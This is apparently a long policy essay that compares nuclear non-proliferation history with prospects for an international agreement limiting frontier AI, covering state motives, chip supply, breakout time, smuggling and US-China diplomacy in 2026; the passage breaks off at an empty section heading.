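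Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but ran a weapons programme until 1977, when American pressure ended it. By then China had tested a bomb, the United Nations had expelled Taiwan in 1971, and the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from the island in 1974. Taiwan resumed the work in 1987, after the United States had cancelled its defence treaty with Taiwan. A senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was informing for the CIA exposed the programme, and the United States shut it down in 1988. Both Taiwan and South Korea pursued weapons after signing the treaty and stopped because of American pressure.

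Sweden was neutral and had no defence treaty. It lay under the route that Soviet and American bombers would take in a war, and its government explored building a bomb from 1954. The governing Social Democrats were split and kept postponing the decision, while the armed forces gradually realised that a bomb would take money from aircraft and ships. Sweden also had more protection than it admitted. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, cite a Swedish government commission that documented secret preparations to receive Western military help against the Soviet Union. Sweden signed the treaty in August 1968.

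### States without a protector

South Africa feared Soviet and Cuban support for its enemies more than it feared any neighbour. Monteiro and Debs rate it as about seven times as powerful as Angola, its main adversary. In 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. F.W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the bombs dismantled and took the country into the treaty in 1991. He wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and white rule was also about to end.

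When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were left in Ukraine. The new state badly needed money, fuel for its power stations and good relations with the West, and both the United States and Russia insisted that it send the warheads to Russia. Ukraine agreed in 1994 in return for reactor fuel, American aid and written security assurances, and joined the treaty that December.

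Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 and then secretly broke it. According to Monteiro and Debs, Libya concluded in a review in 1990 and 1991 that an American attack had become more likely now that the Soviet Union no longer balanced the United States. Over the next decade it tried several times to trade its nuclear programme for normal relations, was rebuffed, and stepped up its nuclear work. The United States and Britain accepted the trade in 2003, after years of sanctions on Libya and shortly after the American invasion of Iraq.

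### The pattern and the cases that break it

Monteiro and Debs code the rivals and nuclear-armed allies for all 13 states below except Japan and Ukraine. Trust, dependence and grievance are harder to code, and those entries are judgements about the period when each state made its main decision.

| State | Outcome | Nuclear-armed or stronger rival | Trusted protector | Dependence on the United States | Complaint of unequal treatment |
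|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Signed 1969 | Soviet Union | Yes, with doubts | High | Strong |
| Japan | Signed 1970 | China, Soviet Union | Yes | High | Strong |
| South Korea | Gave up 1976 | North Korea, backed by China and the Soviet Union | Yes, with growing doubts | High | Little |
| Taiwan | Gave up 1977 and 1988 | China | Partly, and less after 1979 | High | Little |
| Sweden | Signed 1968 | Soviet Union | Informal | Moderate | Some |
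| South Africa | Disarmed; joined 1991 | None left by 1991 | No | Low | Some |
| Ukraine | Disarmed; joined 1994 | Russia | No | Moderate, for aid | Little |
| Libya | Gave up 2003 | United States, Israel | No | Low, but hurt by sanctions | Some, about Israel |
| India | Never joined | China | No | Moderate, for food in the 1960s | Strong |
| Pakistan | Never joined | India | No, after 1971 | Moderate, for aid and arms | About India |
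| Israel | Never joined | Arab neighbours together | No | Growing, for arms | Little |
| North Korea | Left 2003 | United States | China, not fully trusted | Low | Strong |
| Iran | Member, in breach | United States, Israel | No | None after 1979 | Strong |

Nearly every state in the table had a dangerous rival, so having one does not distinguish those that accepted the treaty from those that refused or left it. Complaints about unequal treatment do not distinguish them either. West Germany and Japan objected to the treaty's two classes of member and signed anyway. Argentina and Brazil rejected it for decades as discriminatory, but Monteiro and Debs find no real outside threat behind either country's nuclear programme. In 1984 Brazil's air force proposed exploding a nuclear device in March 1985, and the president refused because he feared the foreign reaction and saw no gain in security.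 Both countries joined in the 1990s, when they wanted better relations with Washington, although the treaty was no fairer than before.

The clearest difference is that the states that accepted the treaty were more likely to have a protector they trusted and could not do without. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and, for a time, Taiwan had such a protector, and none of the five difficult states did.

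Dependence on the United States restrained a state only when Washington cared more about stopping the bomb than about its other aims. Pakistan and Israel both relied on American aid or arms, but Washington was unwilling to withhold them when it mattered. India relied on American grain in the mid-1960s, but the Johnson administration never seriously tried to use this as leverage.

South Africa, Ukraine and Libya don't fit the pattern, because they gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programs without a protector. The outside threat to South Africa had faded. Ukraine needed Western help to survive as a state, and Libya was far from a working bomb and wanted the sanctions lifted.

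Britain and France are harder to explain, because both were American allies and built the bomb anyway. West Germany, another ally, did not, likely because it was on the front line, depended on foreign troops and had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Superior French strength does not explain the difference between France and West Germany, because Monteiro and Debs put French power at 0.19 of the Soviet Union's and West German power at 0.22.

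Thirteen cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and hindsight is especially likely to bias the column on trust. Knowing that Pakistan built a bomb makes it easy to decide that Pakistan never trusted the United States.

### What the larger studies found

Statistical studies avoid some of this by including countries that never considered a bomb. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to the bomb into three stages and used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it has not already done so. A state was more likely to move towards the bomb if it was more economically developed, faced outside threats, had no great-power guarantee and was poorly integrated into the world economy.

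Other scholars had begun to doubt that security guarantees worked, so Bleek and Lorber (2013) tested them more closely in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*. They combined a statistical analysis with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s and found that guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek a bomb.

Gerzhoy's evidence looks less favourable to guarantees. The article counts 12 of 27 states under American protection that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, a figure Miller (2016) highlights in a review, *Article Review 50*. Several of these states, including South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany, had American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil. The two findings are compatible because the United States tended to protect states in serious danger, which were also the most likely to want a bomb. Even a useful guarantee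 would therefore often appear to fail.

Miller adds that Gerzhoy leaves it unclear how much reassurance must accompany a threat. West Germany became interested in the bomb again when President Johnson dropped plans for a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet under shared control, even though American troops stayed.

Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance* argues that American coercion did less to stop allies' nuclear programmes than scholars assume, and that allies' economic or technological reliance on the United States did more, according to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka’s Atomic Assurance*. It is hard to tell from the South Korean case which mattered more, because Washington threatened the alliance and the reactor financing at the same time.

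*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) applies the selection problem to sanctions. Sanctions have a poor record against programmes already under way, as with Pakistan, but Miller argues that this record leaves out the governments that never started because they had too much to lose. He tested this using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that after Congress made sanctions a credible threat in the late 1970s, the threat deterred states that depended on the United States, and only isolated, inward-looking governments went on to seek the bomb. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

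Taiwan's second programme, in 1987, looks like an exception, since Taiwan depended on trade and American arms. Critics in a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF also object that Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part in restraining other states and the tighter export rules of the mid-1970s. Those rules came at nearly the same time as the sanctions laws, so they may have caused some of the decline that Miller attributes to sanctions.

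The most sceptical study is by the political scientist Mark Bell, who in 2016 examined 31 variables that earlier statistical work had used to explain proliferation. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, describe three methods:

- Extreme bounds analysis checks whether a variable still matters when the analyst changes which other variables are in the model.
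- Cross-validation builds a model on some of the cases and tests it on the rest.
- Random forests divide the data again and again to find complicated combinations of causes.

Bell tested 31 variables and found that none consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The published models also did little better on unseen cases than an extremely simple model. These results are less surprising given how little data there is. Monteiro and Debs list only 31 programmes in 27 countries, or one programme for each variable.

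Bell does not conclude that threats or guarantees have no effect, since a weak correlation can come from a poor measure. Solingen and Malnight point out that statistical studies often test Solingen's theory about outward-looking coalitions by using a country's volume of trade, but South Korea's president adopted an export strategy in 1964, when the country still traded very little. They are defending Solingen's own theory, but their point about measurement is sound. Kaplow objects that most studies assume the same causes operated in 1945 and 2010. Guarantees and dependence on the United States therefore look like real influences on average, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a particular government will do, especially about a different technology.

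### Forecasts and outcomes

President Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear-capable states drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to Asterisk, McNamara expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa built one later in the decade, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. McNamara's list left out Pakistan and North Korea.

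When Kennedy spoke, four states had nuclear weapons. Six more have built them since, and South Africa has given them up, which leaves nine.

American intelligence analysts did better than Kennedy's warning suggests. Miller (2021) scored close to 200 of their judgements about foreign nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80 per cent were correct. Their accuracy rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 92 per cent in 1960, according to the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*. In 1957 and 1958 they were right in only six of the 14 judgements they expressed with certainty. Most of their mistakes were false alarms, often about American allies such as Canada, Italy and West Germany. Miller concludes that the analysts learned from these failures.

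India's nuclear test in 1974 renewed alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons. A year later, the CIA listed ten countries as potential nuclear powers, whereas in the 1960s it had expected only one more within a decade. The agencies disagreed most about Japan. In the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74*, the intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and Navy saw a strong chance that Japan would decide it needed the bomb, perhaps in the early 1980s. Others thought Japan would decide this only after a major shift among the great powers and a clear threat to Japan. A December 1975 update, the Wilson Center's *Memorandum to Holders of Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 4-1-74* (1975), covered the earliest dates by which Taiwan, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil, among others, could technically have a nuclear device. Of those six,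 only Pakistan and South Africa built one.

These lists mostly recorded which countries could build a bomb, though they are often cited as failed predictions. When Miller scored the 1974 estimate on what it actually predicted, 89 per cent of its judgements were right. The larger forecasts went wrong mainly when people assumed that a country able to build a bomb would do so. These forecasts may also have helped to prevent the spread they described, because fear of dozens of nuclear states was a large part of why Washington pressed its allies so hard.

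### What happened to Libya and Ukraine

A government deciding whether to give up a weapon will want to know how others fared after doing so. Libya did well at first. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 a rebellion broke out against Muammar Gaddafi, NATO aircraft bombed his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October.

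Nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and he had never had a bomb to give up. But the governments that bombed him included the two that had negotiated his disarmament, and they probably would not have done so if he had finished a weapon. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, argued that Washington had repeatedly punished adversaries that limited their nuclear programmes, and that this would make sanctions less effective. This fits Miller's theory, because the threat of sanctions gives a government little reason to stop its nuclear programme if it expects punishment either way.

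Ukraine gave up far more. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to fight for Ukraine, and the only specific help they had promised was to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

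Many analysts object that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to trade. It had custody of the warheads, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine would have had to replace the controls and learn to maintain the warheads without a warhead industry of its own, while Russia threatened it and the West withheld aid. But it had skilled engineers and a factory that had built some of the missiles, so it might have gained control within a few years. No one can know whether it could have stayed independent that long.

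This objection weakens the claim that disarmament caused the invasion, but it does much less to show that the security assurances were reliable, because Russia broke its promise whether or not Ukraine could have launched the weapons it gave up. South Africa and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons and nobody has invaded them, but neither had a large neighbour that wanted its territory enough to fight for it.

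Of the eight states that accepted the treaty, only Libya and Ukraine have since faced a foreign invasion or bombing campaign, and neither had an ally bound to defend it. The invasion of Ukraine led Sweden, which had relied on informal Western help since the 1950s, to join NATO in 2024.

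## How far does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI hold?

The nuclear cases can guide predictions about AI only if the two technologies give governments similar reasons to refuse limits. Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both depend on a scarce input, which suppliers can withhold from states that refuse. But AI has far more civilian value, is easier to copy and is harder to inspect. A government would therefore probably have more reasons to refuse an AI agreement than to refuse the NPT, unless it believed that advanced AI could destroy even the country that built it.

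### A scarce input

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) rejects most of the nuclear comparison but accepts that both technologies need physical inputs that few can produce. A frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips.

Advanced chips probably come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Pakistan equipped its enrichment plant with parts from ordinary engineering firms. A country that wanted to make its own advanced chips would find it much harder to get the equipment.

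This makes refusal less likely among states that buy their chips, provided suppliers act together from the start. Nuclear suppliers did not, and the early holdouts lost little trade. The threat of a cut-off is weaker against a state that can make its own chips, and it gives other states a reason to try to make theirs. China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips.

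### Civil value and private developers

A state could give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI's peaceful and dangerous uses cannot be separated in this way, because a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Companies also build AI to make money, which was never a government's reason for building nuclear weapons. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 per cent of the country's GDP.

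The civil value of AI is a strong reason to refuse limits, though how strong depends on the terms. Under a ceiling on new training, a country would lose future improvements but could keep using existing models. Civil value also gives an agreement more to offer. Access to chips would be a better inducement than reactors were in 1968, when many governments didn't need them and could buy them without joining the treaty.

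Most AI developers are private companies. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments closely guard their nuclear weapons, while the US government has less control over the leading AI companies. These companies could lobby against an agreement, much as India's atomic scientists lobbied for a nuclear test, and they have far more money. They would also keep lobbying after their government joined. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose.

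Etel Solingen argues that exporters and investors hold governments back from nuclear weapons because they fear isolation. Private ownership also makes this theory harder to apply to AI, since many of the same people have money in the technology and would oppose limits on it. But they would still fear sanctions, so a company with many foreign customers might prefer an agreement to a trade war.

### What inspectors could see

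Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

Inspectors who find a data centre still don't know what its chips are doing, so Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors inside, installing cameras, measuring power use and rerunning some of the declared work to check that the owner described it honestly. The same chips may hold a company's trade secrets or an intelligence agency's files, so a government would expose much more than it does when it opens a reactor. It might also learn less about its rivals, because a training run leaves no physical residue in the building like the uranium particles that inspectors found at undeclared sites in Iran. Both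 problems make governments more likely to refuse an agreement.

### No test that marks success

The NPT used nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, to decide which states counted as nuclear powers. AI has no equivalent event. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities, but they propose limiting training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

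AI has no clear equivalent of a nuclear test, so a government that dislikes an agreement's ceiling can call it arbitrary and use that as another argument for refusing to sign. But it also has less need to refuse, since it could sign and then move quietly towards the ceiling. Israel has had nuclear weapons for more than half a century without acknowledging a test, and an undeclared AI system would be easier to keep quiet about. The lack of a test probably makes open refusal a little less likely and hedging much more likely.

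### Danger to the builder

A government that builds a bomb usually expects it to make the country safer. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, might endanger everyone, including its builders, if people could not control it. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. A government that believed this would have less reason to refuse an AI agreement than India or Israel had to refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because building the system would not protect it.

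The argument can only influence governments that believe it, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt development. Even a government that believes the argument may not stop. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he thought others would build superintelligence without him. A government that expected its rivals to cheat could reason the same way.

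A shared danger also makes each refusal more serious. The NPT has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it or disputing their membership. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the agreement they propose could not tolerate even one being built. A single state that refused to join and had enough chips could therefore demand major concessions. An agreement aimed at lesser dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, could survive a few refusals.

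### Latent AI capability

A state's latent AI capability consists of its chips, data centres, electricity, researchers and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Much of this accumulates through ordinary business. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Judging from its figures, the world's total AI computing power by spring 2026 was equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measurement.

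Intent is harder to infer from AI chips than from enriched uranium. Iran had no convincing civil use for uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but a country with 100,000 AI chips may simply have a large cloud computing industry.

Some of these ingredients take longer to acquire than others. Finke reports that the fastest a frontier data centre has been built is about four months, and that the fastest planned one-gigawatt site will take 12 months. Researchers with the skills to advance frontier AI are also scarce, and Scher and colleagues guess that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

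Model weights are the easiest ingredient to get. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more training compute than the draft treaty would allow, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A state could train one of these further. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit further training of older models to a tenth of the main compute ceiling.

Chips also go out of date, typically within a few years, so a state that lost access to new ones would gradually lose much of its latent capability. Enriched uranium keeps indefinitely, so Iran could leave its stock in a tunnel and still have it years later.

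### A worked example of breakout time

Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for any training run. A state that decided to break the agreement would reach this ceiling in about 2.5 billion seconds divided by its number of H100 chips. This assumes that the chips are already connected in a working data centre, with power, staff, data and software ready. It also assumes that the state gets useful work from 40 per cent of each chip's capacity of about 10^15 operations per second, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

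| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Same capability after three years of better algorithms | A run 1,000 times larger, with today's algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About five years | About two months | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | About a month | About a day | About 80 years |
| 100,000 | About seven hours | About 15 minutes | About nine and a half months |

The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that a group of 16 would need two years rather than five, because they assume 50 per cent use and a less precise form of arithmetic that roughly doubles the chips' speed.

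The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb. A state with 100,000 chips could pass the AI ceiling in as little as seven hours, before other governments had time to meet. In practice it would take longer, because real runs suffer breakdowns and that many chips would work inefficiently on such a small job. A state that had to build its data centre first would need at least several months, which is closer to Iran's one year.

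Passing the ceiling would not by itself give a state a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows. If a dangerous system needed 1,000 times more computation than the ceiling, training it on 100,000 chips would take more than nine months. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI system needs, so the warning time could be anywhere from hours to most of a year.

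Better algorithms shorten it further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or 27-fold in three years. The table's third column assumes this continues. A single discovery can also deliver roughly two years' progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the requirement about sevenfold. Iran's newer centrifuges shortened its breakout time too, but a bomb still required the same amount of enrichment. With AI, the requirement shrinks, and counting chips would not reveal the change. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which governments may find harder to accept than a limit on hardware.

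They acknowledge the objection that leaving chips in place makes breakout too quick. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen the time to breakout to a decade or more, but would also sacrifice the benefits of today's AI. Their proposal keeps the chips and relies on detection and enforcement. Each member would then have reason to keep its own chips ready in case another broke out, so many would be hedging even if none intended to cheat.

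### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is the closest AI counterpart to A.Q. Khan's nuclear network, and it is already much larger in volume. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

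The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The researchers combined evidence of chips leaving legal channels with evidence of sales inside China, and assumed that outsiders detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling. Publicly alleged cases alone involve almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet ruled on most of them. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but the only shipments they explicitly alleged had reached China were servers worth $510 million.

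Trade records point in the same direction. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traced diverted chips through public documents, says its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

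Khan's customers had to assemble and run thousands of delicate centrifuges, which Libya never managed, whereas a smuggled server needs little more than electricity, cooling and a network. Under the worked example's assumptions, 660 chips, a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate, could reach the ceiling in about six weeks. But chips go out of date, so buyers need new shipments regularly, and catching one regular smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments.

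A developer can also train models on chips abroad instead of importing the chips. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Nuclear smuggling has no real counterpart to this, since a state that enriched uranium abroad would still have to bring the uranium back. Renting chips abroad is often legal under American rules, so stopping it would require new law as well as better policing.

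### Copied and published models

Developers can imitate a stronger model without obtaining its weights through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude chatbot, according to Fox News. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese groups of distillation on an "industrial scale", which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

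Distillation would probably threaten an AI agreement less than smuggling would. Distillation requires a stronger model that someone else has trained and offered to customers, so if the leading developers stopped training larger models, imitators would soon have nothing new to copy.

Stolen weights would be more serious than copied answers, because the thief would get the finished model and could skip the expensive training. The American accusations of 2026 mainly concern copied answers. That is only limited reassurance, since weights are a computer file and their theft might go unnoticed. Klyman and Piliero observe that reactors, fuel and centrifuges, by contrast, are relatively easy to spot when they cross a border.

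AI models can spread without theft when developers publish the weights. Nobody can recall published weights, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove the safety restrictions with a little more training. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. A similar ban on transferring AI systems would have to cover publication, and would come too late for models already online.

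The ease of copying AI makes states more likely, on balance, to refuse an agreement. Joining adds less to a government's safety if its rivals can get the technology anyway, and suppliers have less power to punish a state that stays out. Countries that mainly want to use AI are less likely to refuse, because a free model that is good enough removes much of their reason to train one.

### Do the motives carry over?

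Critics of the nuclear comparison think it leads governments towards the wrong kind of agreement. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that nuclear arsenals, unlike most AI risk, belong to a handful of states, stay in known places and answer to chains of command. Nuclear weapons have taken decades to reach nine states, while Chinese models went from a small minority to a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, between February and September 2026.

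Klyman and Piliero doubt that anyone can contain AI technology, so they would focus on limiting what states do with it. Their examples are the Outer Space Treaty, which lets states develop powerful rockets but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in space, and a 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Promises about behaviour can fail too. If the distillation charges are true, Chinese companies found another way to take American know-how, by querying chatbots, which the pledge did not cover.

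The critics are largely right about what an agreement could control, but this does not settle which governments would refuse to join. McNamara, who sets out both sides of the debate, finds that leaders often expect a country that falls behind in AI to lose its standing as a great power. Russian President Vladimir Putin has predicted that the leader in AI will dominate the world order, and has compared his country's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme. Fear of a rival and the desire for status also drove nuclear decisions, and neither motive depends on how uranium or computer chips work.

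The remedies for refusal may apply less well to AI than the motives for it. States that accepted the NPT were more likely than those that refused to have a protector they trusted, and an American promise to retaliate could substitute for a West German bomb. A promise to retaliate would not replace the economic growth or military advantages that a country gave up by limiting its AI. To make up for these losses, the protector would have to share its own AI systems, and keep sharing them as they improved.

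## Would the United States and China accept limits on their own AI?

The NPT let states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union could sponsor it without giving up much. Many proposed AI agreements would restrict the countries that lead in AI. Under the ceiling that Scher and colleagues suggest, American and Chinese developers could no longer train models as large as those they already have. The most damaging refusals may therefore come from those countries. The NPT survived without India, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve little if the United States or China stayed out.

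By early December 2026, neither government had accepted any limit on how large a model its companies may train. China's leaders say they want common rules, and President Trump says he opposes them. Neither government has yet had to accept or refuse a treaty with such a limit, so any forecast has to be based on their motives and the smaller steps they have taken.

### Motives on each side

Each government has reason to fear the other. The White House's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with Trump's statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve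 humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's fear can be inferred from its heavy reliance on American chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to them, including in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

West Germany and Japan agreed to forgo nuclear weapons while under American protection. Neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally whose AI could replace its own, so the remedy that worked best in the nuclear cases isn't available to either.

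China's leaders may also fear AI itself. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a newspaper column, reports that the country's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. That fear would give the party a reason to limit AI within China, but it can do so without a treaty.

Concern for status probably makes the United States less willing to accept limits on its AI and China more willing. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and a limit would work against that. China can gain standing by helping to write the rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). India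 objected to joining the NPT as a second-class member, whereas China would have a part in drafting an AI agreement.

American companies are a more divided lobby than India's atomic scientists were. Mahmood writes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September for slower frontier development. But their companies also need enormous sums from investors. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a company might welcome a limit that also bound its competitors but fight one that applied only to itself. Chinese companies need investors too, and by Mahmood's figures Chinese AI shares had fallen 40 per cent since June.

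The biggest difference between the two governments is America's existing lead in AI. Epoch AI's median estimate of chip smuggling implies that China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Mahmood puts China's own production of AI computing power at about 4 per cent of America's, but gives no source. The two countries' best models are much closer, six to twelve months apart by some estimates that Mahmood cites.

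The American lead matters because it affects which country would give up more under an agreement. An equal ceiling on training runs would constrain the United States more, since China could catch up to the ceiling but the United States could not move beyond it. A freeze on the number of chips would put China at a disadvantage by making the American lead in hardware permanent. China could then object, as India did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the agreement creates two classes of member.

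### From Paris to Shenzhen

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States declined to. The statement set no limits, so the refusal is better evidence of the new administration's attitude than of what it would do with an actual treaty. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

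American domestic policy has since moved a little. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but on 2 June 2026 he signed an order that sets up voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed the signing ceremony for a similar order because he had doubts about the policy, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

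Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official list of results, describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. The two sides scheduled another session for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

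A channel like this would be useful because it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not limit either country's AI development. A week after Xi left, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific governments. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks. According to China's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

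Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work. The promise covers only how AI is used, which is the kind Klyman and Piliero favour, so both countries can still train whatever they like. Bessent said that their competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement.

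### What the "AI accord" is

The "AI accord" that press reports often mentioned in the autumn of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Readers could easily mistake it for a deal with China, because it appeared four days after Xi's visit ended. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

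The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), it creates no legally binding rules and refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Only the US government took part, and no Chinese company signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

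The accord could make a later treaty easier, because companies that are used to outside auditors have less to fear from inspectors. It could also make one harder by letting the White House argue that the companies already have the problem under control, and Sacks's reaction suggests that this effect came first.

### When restraint would be rational

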